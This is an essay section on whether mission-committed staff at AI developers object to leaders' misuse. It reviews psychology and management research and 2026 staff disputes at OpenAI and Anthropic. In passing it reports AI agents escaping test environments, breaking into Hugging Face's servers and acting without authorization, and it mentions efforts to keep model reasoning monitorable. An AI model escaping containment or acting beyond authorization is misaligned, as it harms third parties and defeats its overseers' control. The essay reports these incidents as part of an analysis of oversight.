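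## Research on whether committed people object more or less

Almost all of OpenAI's staff objected to its board in 2023, but they did so in support of the chief executive, so the episode is a poor guide to whether committed people would object to a leader. Psychologists and management researchers have studied the question more directly, in experiments and surveys with tens of thousands of participants in total, and their findings seem to conflict. Some found that the members most attached to a group are the most willing to criticize it, while others found that the most attached employees lie for their company.

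Most of these researchers measured identification, meaning how far a person defines herself as a member of a group or organization. Kelman used the same word for a reason to go along with a demand. Here it means only the attachment, regardless of what the person does because of it.

### When attachment leads to dissent

In 2008 the psychologist Dominic Packer proposed the normative conflict model, which holds that people break with a group's norms for different reasons. Some have stopped caring about the group and are distancing themselves from it, while others think a norm is bad for the group and want to change it. Strongly identified members usually conform more than weakly identified ones. But the model predicts that they will challenge a norm they believe harms the group, because they care about the group, whereas weakly identified members who notice the same harm can just withdraw.

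*Voices of Loyal Members*, a study of why employees speak up, adds that people who identify strongly with their organization are likely to have higher status in it, which gives them more confidence when they object.

*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) tested the model in four studies. In one, strongly identified members recalling past disagreements in their groups said they had spoken up for the group's sake. Two experiments are better evidence, because people may remember their motives as nobler than they were. Participants thought about how a norm could harm either their group or individuals. Strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to individuals. In a 2009 study that Packer's Group Processes Lab lists among its publications, strongly identified members dissented about collective problems while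 weakly identified members stayed silent.

If this holds at work, Ruth's attachment to the company gives her little extra reason to object to switching off the log if she is mainly worried about her own legal risk, but more if she is thinking about what secret access could do to the company. A clever chief executive who wanted the log off would therefore treat her worry as personal and offer her a reassuring letter from a lawyer.

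The same person may also object one week and conform the next. In *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions*, Packer, Fujita and Chasteen (2014) argued that committed members want their group to be stable now and to improve over time, and that dissent risks stability for the sake of improvement. In two experiments, they led some participants to think more abstractly, which makes people favor long-term goals. Among these participants, those who identified strongly with the group were more willing to dissent than those who identified weakly. An engineer with a deadline and an urgent message from her boss is probably not thinking abstractly, so her commitment may not make her more willing to object.

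Dahling and Gutworth (2017) pointed out in *Loyal rebels?* that most early tests of the model used informal groups or groups united by an opinion. Such groups can't dismiss a member or cancel her shares. Dahling and Gutworth tested the model among working adults and studied constructive deviance, which means breaking an organization's rules for good reasons. Stronger identification went with more constructive deviance only when people felt a lot of psychological discomfort. Gutworth (2013), in *Applying the Normative Conflict Model to Organizational Deviance*, found that seeing a gap between how things are done and how they should be done can lead to destructive as well as constructive rule-breaking. Which kind employees turned to depended on their emotional commitment to the organization.

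An employee's attachment makes her object only if she feels that something is wrong, and a leader can prevent that feeling without silencing anyone. *The double-edged sword effect of ethical leadership on constructive deviance* argues that leaders whom staff see as ethical may do this unintentionally. They listen to suggestions and discuss values with their staff, which improves the organization's norms and makes those norms seem more legitimate. Vendrov's account of early Anthropic fits this, since the leadership's responsiveness to criticism was one reason he suppressed his doubts. This is usually harmless, because an organization with better norms needs fewer objections. It becomes dangerous if the leader changes and staff still assume that his requests are sound.

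Another paper on the Group Processes Lab's list found that strongly identified members criticize their own group less when the context involves another group. *Social Identity and Dissent* reports experiments with left-leaning and right-leaning Israelis. Participants who identified strongly with their side were more willing to break with its norms when doing so also opposed the other side, particularly on charged issues. People punished dissent more when it moved toward the other side's position, and those who identified strongly with their own side punished it most.

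Staff at AI developers distrust some rival companies, so the same act of dissent could look loyal or disloyal depending on how the leader describes it. An employee who wants her company to be more careful than a reckless competitor is trying to make it less like that competitor. But if her chief executive persuades her colleagues that caution would give the competitor the lead, she will seem to be helping it. Telling Ruth that the log might leak to a rival therefore also makes refusing look like helping that rival.

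### Wrongdoing for the company's sake

Employees who care about their company may do wrong on its behalf. Management researchers call this unethical pro-organizational behavior, and a typical example is deceiving a customer to protect the firm. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, predicted that employees who identified strongly with their organization would do more of it. Their two field studies supported this only for employees who also believed strongly in returning favors. Umphress and colleagues thought these employees might expect a future reward from the company.

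Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2023) later pooled many such studies, with data on 20,957 people, in *Exploring the Antecedents of Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior (UPB)*. The factors they linked to this behavior included identification with the organization and with the supervisor. But it is less clear that people act this way out of devotion. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), another meta-analysis, found that the evidence favored self-interest as an explanation and proposed a new definition of the behavior that allows for both motives.

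This slightly strengthens the case for mission-aligned hiring, which tries to screen out people who cheat in the hope of a reward. But at a company where colleagues admire service to the mission, the reward for misleading a regulator might be their respect or a more important job rather than money. A culture interview that screens out greedy people might still let through someone who wants those rewards.

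Managers would also find it hard to identify people who act unethically for their employer from their other conduct. *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 55 studies with 18,074 participants. People who did more unethical things for their employer also did more organizational citizenship behavior, such as helping colleagues beyond what the job requires. The correlation was 0.226, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also had more negative attitudes toward their work, with a correlation of 0.242. These correlations can't show whether the negative attitudes come before or after the unethical conduct.

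Bingham, one of the researchers on the 2010 paper, told BYU News that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, was "a classic example of a high-functioning, high-mission, strong-values organization". The example shows that executives can behave very badly at a company with strong stated values. It can't show that Enron's sense of mission caused the fraud, because it is only one company and its executives also made a great deal of money from the fraud. Enron also had a whistleblower, Sherron Watkins.

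*Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harms of identifying strongly with an organization, describes earlier research on an extreme form called "over-identification". People who over-identify depend on belonging to the organization for almost all their needs, and may suppress their own disagreement and support unethical behavior. They would make poor safeguards even if they joined for the best reasons.

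### Covering for the boss

Lying to a customer for the company's benefit is different from helping a chief executive deceive the company. Misuse by a leader will often involve deceiving the company, so it matters whether loyalty to the organization makes people more or less willing to help.

Hana Huang Johnson and Elizabeth Umphress examined what they called unethical pro-supervisor behavior in a laboratory study and two field studies. In the laboratory study, participants filled in a form about the facilitator who had run their session. Several statements on the form described things she had not done, so participants who agreed with them were lying to help her. In the field studies, employees reported how often they had done things like concealing a supervisor's mistake. Overall, people who identified more with their organization or their supervisor were more likely to behave unethically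 for the supervisor. The relationship was weaker among people with a strong moral identity, who see being moral as an important part of who they are.

If loyalty to the institution makes people cover for their boss, a company can't count on that loyalty as a check on the chief executive. But the field questionnaire asked about hiding damaging information from "others", who might have been customers or another team. An employee could easily have thought she was protecting both the supervisor and the company.

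In *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior*, Sun, Shi and Wang (2022) therefore changed "others" to "organization" in the same questionnaire, so that each act deceived the company or someone in it for the supervisor's benefit. They surveyed 578 Chinese employees three times at two-week intervals, measuring identification in the first survey and the unethical acts in the last. With this wording, employees who identified more with the organization reported fewer such acts. They also felt more obliged to look after the organization, which partly explained the result in Sun and colleagues' analysis.

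The correlation was only −0.14. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 46 percent of employees with above-average identification would report more such acts than the typical employee, compared with about 54 percent of the rest. A company could not rely on so small a difference to stop one determined executive. The answers were also all self-reported, and people who are proud of their company may be less willing to admit that they deceived it.

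The two sets of studies differ in more than one word, so the wording may not have caused the reversal. Sun and colleagues recruited from an online panel in China and asked specifically about the direct supervisor. But their explanation is plausible and fits the normative conflict model. Loyalty to an organization restrains people from helping a boss when they can see that his interests differ from the organization's, but it may lead them to help him when they can't. Ruth's chief executive hides that difference by mentioning a merger, which makes his private request sound like company business.

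Sun and colleagues also asked whether supervisors favored subordinates they had good personal relationships with. Where employees saw more of this cronyism, their sense of obligation to the organization restrained them less. They may have concluded that people there get ahead by covering for the boss. Time spent with one boss did not seem to corrupt people by itself. Employees who had worked longer under their direct supervisor reported slightly fewer such acts (a correlation of −0.17), although so did older employees and those with more years in the job.

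### Who reports wrongdoing

Refusing to cover for a leader may not be enough if the leader can ask someone else, so it also matters whether employees report wrongdoing. Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing to a person or organization, inside or outside the company, that might be able to stop it. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 participants. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to people's intention to report than to whether they actually did. Their work and later reviews also found that personal moral values do not consistently predict whistleblowing. That should concern supporters of mission-aligned hiring, who expect good values to lead to action.

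*Organizational Commitment and Whistle-Blowing* tested two opposing ideas about commitment on a national sample of American management accountants. One is that committed employees are "reformers" who report wrongdoing to put the company right, and the other is that they are "organization men" who keep quiet to protect it. The results suggested that both ideas are partly true, because the accountants' intention to report rose with commitment up to a moderate level and then fell.

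If the same curve applies at an AI developer, a company that keeps demanding more commitment could eventually make its staff less willing to report. Nobody knows at what level of commitment that willingness would peak. The accountants were committed to an employer, and commitment to a mission could have a different effect. Accountants also belong to a profession with its own rules, while AI engineers mostly don't.

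People also find it harder to report someone they like. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022), a meta-analysis of 22 experiments with 4,316 participants, found that a personal bond with the wrongdoer reduced the intention to report by 0.46 standard deviations. Being close to the wrongdoer in rank increased it by 0.34. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran had earlier found a strong positive correlation between closeness to the wrongdoer and the intention to report, but they thought closeness might mean either a personal bond or a similar position in the hierarchy, which the 2022 paper separated.

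These figures mean that if you pick one person who feels close to a wrongdoer and one who doesn't, the second would be more willing to report about 63 percent of the time. If you pick one person near the wrongdoer's rank and one far below it, the person of similar rank would be more willing about 60 percent of the time.

A popular chief executive benefits from both effects. He ranks far above most of his staff, and if he answers their messages and shares his thoughts with them every fortnight, many will feel they know him. Batolas and colleagues thought closeness in rank and personal closeness would usually work against each other, because friendships are more common among people of equal rank. A leader with a large personal following is an exception, since his employees feel close to him but rank below him. The experiments did not test that combination, and they measured participants' intentions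 in imagined cases.

Researchers rely on hypothetical cases because real whistleblowers are hard to find. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, notes that one research team needed four years to find and contact 127 of them. Oelrich surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia about corruption and fraud, and compared hypothetical decisions with real ones. The same factors mattered in both, but people facing a hypothetical decision underestimated how much real decisions are affected by fear of retaliation and by the company's compliance measures, such as training, a code of conduct and a designated compliance officer.

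This gives some support to people who stress bargaining power and outside rules, because both factors belong to the situation and not to the person. It also adds to the doubts about culture interviews. A candidate who honestly says she would report her chief executive is making a hypothetical decision, and will probably underestimate how much fear would affect her when she has a job to lose. The same study also gives some evidence against the bargaining-power position, because Oelrich found no sign that status or power made employees more likely to report, although earlier researchers had expected this. But an AI researcher's ability to find another job is a different kind of power from seniority, and Oelrich did not measure it.

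### A boss who has to persuade doubters

The studies so far concern people who object openly or report. Employees can also resist by working less hard on things they don't believe in, and economists have shown how the prospect of this can improve a leader's decisions before anyone complains. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) models an organization of two people. A decision maker has information about which of two projects is better and chooses one, and an implementer who lacks that information carries it out. Each has a favorite project, and success depends on both the choice and the implementer's effort.

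An example with invented numbers illustrates this. A chief executive must choose between a coding product, A, and a medical product, B. Market research that only he sees is equally likely to favor either product, and it is right 70 percent of the time. He values success with A at 1 and success with B at 0.5. An engineer then decides how much effort, e, to put into the chosen product. The chance of success is e multiplied by the probability that the product suits the market. Effort lowers her payoff by e²/2, as in Besley and Ghatak's model, so she does best by setting e to the value she places on success multiplied by her estimate of the probability that the product suits the market.

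Suppose the engineer shares the chief executive's preference for A. If she trusted him to follow the research, she would put effort of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 into A and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 into B. If the research then favored B, choosing B would be worth 0.7 × 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.12, to him, and choosing A would be worth 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.21, so he would choose A anyway. The engineer can work this out, so she learns nothing about the research from his choice of A and reduces her effort to 0.5. When the research favors B, A is then worth 0.15 to him, which is still more than 0.12. He therefore chooses A whatever the research shows, and A succeeds 25 percent of the time.

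Now suppose the engineer prefers B, and values success with A at 0.5 and with B at 1. If the chief executive follows the research, the engineer puts 0.35 into A and 0.7 into B. When the research favors B, choosing B is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.245 to the chief executive, and choosing A is worth 0.3 × 0.35 × 1 = 0.105. When the research favors A, choosing A is worth 0.245 and choosing B is worth 0.105. He therefore follows the research in both cases, and the chosen product succeeds about 37 percent of the time.

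The engineer's doubts also make the chief executive more believable. If she thought he chose A regardless of the evidence, her effort would be only 0.25. It is 0.35 because she knows he would not have asked her to build A without good evidence.

The chief executive's average payoff is 0.25 with the engineer who agrees with him and 0.245 with the doubter, because most of the doubter's successes are with the product the chief executive likes less. He would therefore slightly prefer the engineer who agrees with him, though a board that only wanted a successful product would hire the doubter. This is a reason not to let a leader choose all his own subordinates, even if he is entirely honest.

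Landier and colleagues concluded that only a certain level of disagreement is useful. If the engineer valued success with A at only 0.1, for example, she would do so little work on it that the chief executive would choose B every time, and the research would again make no difference.

Doubters also have a drawback when the leader depends on them for information. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, modeled an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion. She works harder to find evidence, partly because she hopes to change his mind and partly because he will suspect her of hiding something if she has nothing to show. But she reveals less of what she finds, because she may withhold results that support his view. A safety researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may run more tests than a colleague who thinks it is safe, but report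 alarming results more readily than reassuring ones. Her chief executive needs her work, but he should also ask to see the reassuring results.

These models describe honest disagreement about what will work, and they apply less well to misuse. Switching off a log takes a minute, and the result is the same even if Ruth does it halfheartedly, so it matters only whether she does it. *Information Acquisition, Decision Making, and Implementation in Organizations* (Itoh and Morita, 2015) comes a little closer to her position because its implementer may refuse to carry out any project if the cost to her is high. But the model has only two people, so it leaves out the possibility that the leader asks another engineer.

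Landier and colleagues' argument is more relevant to the slower process by which a leader's interpretation of a mission becomes the only one. A chief executive has little reason to check whether something is necessary for the mission if his staff will work equally hard on anything he says is necessary. If some of them would work that hard only when he had good reasons, he has to look for those reasons, and sometimes he will find none.

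### When committed people object

These findings are compatible because attachment makes people want to help the group, and what they do depends on what they think would help. Packer's strong identifiers dissented because they had thought about how a norm could harm the group. The employees in research on unethical pro-organizational behavior may have thought they were helping the company. An employee who loves her company might therefore refuse to hide test results from its board, yet be willing to hide them from a regulator.

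People need a standard that did not come from the leader to see the harm. In Packer's model, members object to a norm when it conflicts with a better one they know of. Johnson and Umphress found that loyalty was less likely to lead people to lie for their boss if they had a strong moral identity, which suggests that such a standard helps. A mission could also provide one, but only if employees can interpret it without the chief executive's help.

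People also have to believe that speaking up could work. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026), a study of people who break with their political group, lists the belief that change is feasible as one motive for dissent. An employee who thinks the chief executive will get his way regardless may conclude that objecting would only get her fired. Her judgment also depends on how she expects her colleagues to react. According to *Redefining Loyalty*, groups are harshest when the dissenter seems selfish, when they feel insecure about their standing, or when they are in conflict with another group. An AI developer in a close race, with a share price to protect, would often be in one of the last two situations.

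The research supports the claim that commitment makes people more likely to object once they already believe the leader is harming something they value. It gives little reason to expect commitment to produce that belief, so strong commitment does not guarantee that they will object.

### How far this applies to AI developers

Very few of the participants resembled the staff of a frontier developer. Those in the early tests of Packer's model belonged to groups that couldn't fire them. The employees Sun and colleagues studied were closest in age, averaging about 30, but they worked in government agencies, state-owned enterprises and a wide range of private firms. Few participants are likely to have had millions of dollars in unvested shares or a rival company eager to hire them.

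The research also mostly measures attachment to a group, an employer or a supervisor. It rarely separates attachment to a purpose from attachment to the organization that professes it, which is the distinction that matters most for mission-aligned hiring. An employee who joined an AI developer because she was worried about AI, and who would work on the problem elsewhere if she had to, might behave quite differently from someone who identifies strongly with a bank. She could be more willing to object, since she could leave the company without leaving the cause, but also more willing to do something unethical if she thought the survival of humanity depended on it.

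Surveys compare people with weak, moderate and strong attachment, but a company that selects for commitment has few weakly attached employees. The relevant difference there is between strong and very strong commitment, and the average correlations are of almost no use in assessing it. The study of management accountants is unusual in testing whether the relationship is curved, and its findings are not encouraging.

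The acts differ in scale too. Most of the surveys concern everyday wrongs such as exaggerating a supervisor's performance, and people may behave better when the stakes are obvious. Ruth's case is worrying because the stakes would not be obvious to her. Her chief executive would ask for something small, and it might feel much like the favors employees in these surveys admitted doing for their bosses.

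## What staff at AI developers did when they disagreed in 2026

The disputes of 2026 give more direct evidence about AI developers. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed with their leaders for most of the year, and several said they had joined for the mission. If belief drives dissent, some of them should have objected even though it harmed them. If bargaining power drives dissent, most of those who objected should be hard to replace.

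### Two resignations in February

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February, when he resigned with a letter on X. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he said people at the company had often found it hard to live up to their values. He was proud of his work there and planned to study poetry. He attributed the peril to a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. His complaint was so general that it gave Anthropic's leaders little to act on, and it is weak evidence for any of the three positions.

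Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week. In an essay for the New York Times, she objected to the company's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote that people tell chatbots about their illnesses and their beliefs about God, and that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She had concluded that OpenAI no longer seemed interested in the questions she had come there to work on. Supporters of mission-aligned hiring would hope that employees who bring their own purpose to a job leave when the company no longer serves it, as she did. But there is no sign that her essay changed the plan. Altman had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, and by the time she left he was defending it as a way to keep ChatGPT free.

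The same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male coworker, which she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and most of her colleagues probably couldn't either when they had to decide whether it was safe to oppose a product.

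### Staff and the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's employees could easily support its refusal to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, but it was harder for them to support its attempt to settle the dispute. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which owns DeepMind, also signed letters at pivotal moments in the companies' dealings with the government.

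If Anthropic's researchers were holding their executives to a limit the executives had set themselves, they were using the mission as a standard for judging leaders. Curi does not describe what the researchers asked for or whether they changed the terms, and she attributes the influence of such people mainly to their scarcity. The episode therefore gives limited support to both mission-aligned hiring and the bargaining-power position.

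### A petition to slow down

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. They included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This was apparently the "pacing the frontier" petition, which 394 OpenAI employees signed. In 2023, when OpenAI was much smaller, about twice as many of its employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

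Signing probably took little courage, because some leaders held similar views. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing to build AI that improves itself was risky. He favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, posted that he was asking himself for the first time "if things are moving too fast", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

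Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training, partly in response to employees' concerns, while they investigated cases in which their models had acted without authorization. But on August 28 OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, the best it had released. The petition shows that people at rival companies who share a worry can act together, which slightly favors mission-aligned hiring, though not whether they would have signed if their leaders had opposed it.

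### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned on September 8. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote in a post on X, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but kept racing because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

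Resigning when he did cost Coxon money. He told Axios that shares at Anthropic begin to vest after six months, and he left after four. If he had a grant like Ruth's, worth $8 million and vesting evenly over four years, two more months would have earned him $1 million. Someone thinking only of his own losses would have kept quiet until November. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could afford to leave more easily than many new employees, but that doesn't explain why he didn't wait.

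Supporters of mission-aligned hiring can fairly say that Coxon made a sacrifice to act on his values. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so its culture had little time to influence him, and his description of people who had been there longer helps the critics. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that such fears can help justify pushing ahead. Ruth's chief executive cites a reckless competitor for the same purpose. Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the race would eventually force it to.

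Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks endorsed his concerns within a day, while still working at Anthropic. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. This was probably harder for an employee to write than an estimate of extinction risk, which industry leaders have discussed openly themselves. Marks, who said he was posting in a personal capacity, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, he and Hubinger were describing a view common among their superiors. Neither seems to have suffered for speaking. Their conduct fits the mission case, but it fits the bargaining-power position equally well, because both lead research teams and would be hard to replace.

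Employees deciding whether to speak up can't know how many people will notice. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Sharma's had about one million in its first two days, and Fortune (2026) counted 6.1 million for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised legislation to pause AI development. Coxon thought his post drew so much attention because of its timing, as AI models had recently escaped from several test environments. He was considering a job at an auditing or transparency organization, and Gizmodo expected him to have more choices than he'd had a week earlier.

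### The donation that Brockman dropped

By the end of September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had abandoned a plan to give a further $25 million to a pro-AI political group, which some of the company's researchers had openly criticized. Staff told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California that would require independent audits.

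Of all the year's disputes, this one best supports the bargaining-power position. The researchers stayed in their jobs, apparently suffered no penalty, and got at least part of what they wanted. Curi wrote that the most sought-after researchers get pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars because there are so few of them, and that this scarcity gives them enormous leverage over their employers. One OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

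There are other explanations. The public had turned against AI, safety incidents had attracted scrutiny, and executives who now expected some regulation wanted to shape it. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company welcomes internal debate but bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. Even if the researchers' leverage was decisive, it explains only why Brockman might have listened. The researchers could have used it to ask for more money, but they used it to influence regulation, seemingly because of their beliefs.

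### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, OpenAI said it had fired three employees. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quoted the company as saying they had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety and had been outspoken. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reported that in early September Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10 percent. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, and three weeks later a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

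Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on October 8 with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to investigate a serious incident. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the letter, OpenAI had no internal policies for such an investigation and was writing them as it went along, and Korbak tried to follow them. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had told his managers what he was doing and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

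OpenAI told Wang, by contrast, that she had accessed an executive's email. She answered that the company had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking to The Information, which had reported that OpenAI's newest model might be harder to monitor.

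OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give specifics or link the firings to communication with METR. Korbak said the company had told him, orally and never in writing, that his communication with METR was the reason. The Straits Times had reported on the first day that the alleged violations included work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

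These accounts are hard to reconcile, though each side has a point. OpenAI had tolerated a lot of criticism that year, including a petition signed by hundreds of its employees, so it seems unlikely to have fired these three only for their opinions. Any company needs rules about confidential information, and someone can break them in good faith. But unlike most of the critics on X, Korbak and Balesni had jobs that put them in regular contact with outsiders who could check what the company did. An executive who wanted fewer such checks would have more reason to fire them than to fire someone who posts about extinction.

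OpenAI had given a similar reason in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking. He had refused to sign the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, and had later given the board a memo criticizing the company's security. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarizes Aschenbrenner's account, in which the document he was accused of leaking contained no private information. The similarity could mean that OpenAI uses its information rules against critics, or that people worried about safety share documents more freely than their employer permits.

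Whoever is right, the dismissals may make the remaining staff more cautious. Wang warned them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next, and the letter describes former colleagues as already afraid to speak. Oelrich found that people tend to underestimate how much fear of retaliation will affect them, so staff who thought in September that they would speak up may have changed their minds in October.

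The three wrote that OpenAI's mission had been "central to our lives" and urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to it. Their belief in the mission gave them a reason to object, but neither that belief nor their being sought-after specialists protected them from dismissal. They could presumably find other work, which would replace their salaries but not their access to the models or to the people investigating them. Of the three positions, the episode best supports the part of the third that concerns outside rules, because the dismissed researchers asked for such rules themselves. They wanted OpenAI to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

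### What former employees said about those who stayed

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and safety reports for twelve model releases, also resigned around this time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that he argued in The Atlantic that AI developers should operate like nuclear plants. Robinson recalled that he and his colleagues had hurried from one release to the next with little time to consider fundamental change. Working at that pace leaves little time for the abstract thinking that Packer, Fujita and Chasteen linked to dissent, so a company could discourage objections just by keeping staff busy.

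On October 5, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in different years. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the interviews, emphasizes that these people knew about the dangers when they joined, and that some joined because of them. Later they lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Some objected to military work, and others thought they could study AI's effects on jobs better from outside.

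Several of the interviews support the critics of mission-aligned hiring. Jeff Wu, who worked at OpenAI for six years and then at Anthropic, said OpenAI played down the most extreme risks because the benefits would be so large. He thought Anthropic needed a story in which its competitors were evil. Coxon said some colleagues at Anthropic, who called themselves "ants", argued at length in essays but readily moved to duller, lower-status jobs if the mission required it. Before he resigned, Coxon talked with the head of research about plans for the coming year and found that some people at Anthropic no longer expected governments to act in time.

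Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said its leaders were very good at listening to everyone and agreeing with them, but then did nothing. Like Vendrov's experience at Anthropic, this suggests that open-minded leaders can hear dissent without changing course. OpenAI also required Kokotajlo to promise not to criticize the company if he wanted to keep his vested shares. He refused to sign when he couldn't be sure of keeping them, though he eventually did. Vested shares therefore protect an employee's freedom to speak only if the company can't take them back.

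Shaya Zarkesh gives the clearest account of how belief can make a problem harder to see. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, in late November (Zarkesh, 2026). He still believes that the company selects for altruism and that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he argues that these beliefs contribute to the problem. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Thinking better of the rivals then means thinking worse of one's own work, which is especially painful for someone whose identity rests on altruism.

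Zarkesh wrote that even while he was questioning Anthropic's effect on the world, he did not fully appreciate his own "motivated reasoning" until he left. He had called the culture a "hive mind" when he worked there, according to the Chinese site ifeng, but only later saw the harm in its distrust of competitors. His account is close to what the critics predict, although he was explaining why he changed his mind. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including a delay to its next large training run. Anthropic probably would not have made them if its staff had all stopped thinking.

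### Objections to policy

Nearly all these people objected to policies. They thought the companies were moving too fast, selling the wrong product or backing the wrong politicians. The journalist Ian Krietzberg told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was not a whistleblower, because his complaint concerned broad ideas, "not specific company wrongdoing". None of the year's dissenters publicly accused a chief executive of using AI to gain power illegitimately.

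The dismissals come closest to misuse. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak because he had told investigators too much, its leaders weakened a check on themselves, which is one of the warning signs. If he broke a reasonable rule, they enforced it clumsily. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell which happened.

Disputes over policy also make dissent easier. The staff had months to think about the pace of AI development, they could read one another's posts, and more than a thousand of them could sign the same petition. Ruth would have none of these advantages when her chief executive made his private request.

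Public dissent could still help an engineer who is given an improper order, because it shows her where her colleagues stand. Singh's officers never learned where theirs stood. After September, everyone at Anthropic knew that two research leaders had criticized the company's readiness and kept their jobs, so an engineer there had better reason to expect support if she refused such an order. Staff at OpenAI had also seen open criticism, but in October they saw three of the critics lose their jobs without a clear explanation.

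### Who kept quiet

The number of dissenters at a company depends on how many staff disagree and how willing they are to speak up. Suppose 300 people at one company disagree with its leaders and 30 speak up, while at another company 30 disagree and all speak up. An outsider sees 30 dissenters at each, although an employee with doubts is ten times as likely to voice them at the second. Nolan wrote that most of the public criticism in such resignations before September was aimed at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff may have had less to complain about or been less willing to complain. Zarkesh noted that few people leave Anthropic, which fits both explanations.

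A comparison with a company that doesn't select for a mission would help, but there is little evidence for one. Curi's account of staff letters covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but does not mention xAI. Its absence could mean that xAI's employees agree with their leaders, that they fear them, or that they have fewer contacts among reporters. Axios noted that researchers at Google have resigned over safety, usually after years there, when their shares had presumably vested. This fits the bargaining-power position better than Coxon's case does. Meta's researchers, many of whom joined for very large pay packages, were among the signers of the July letter, so people evidently can share its concerns without having been screened for them in a culture interview.

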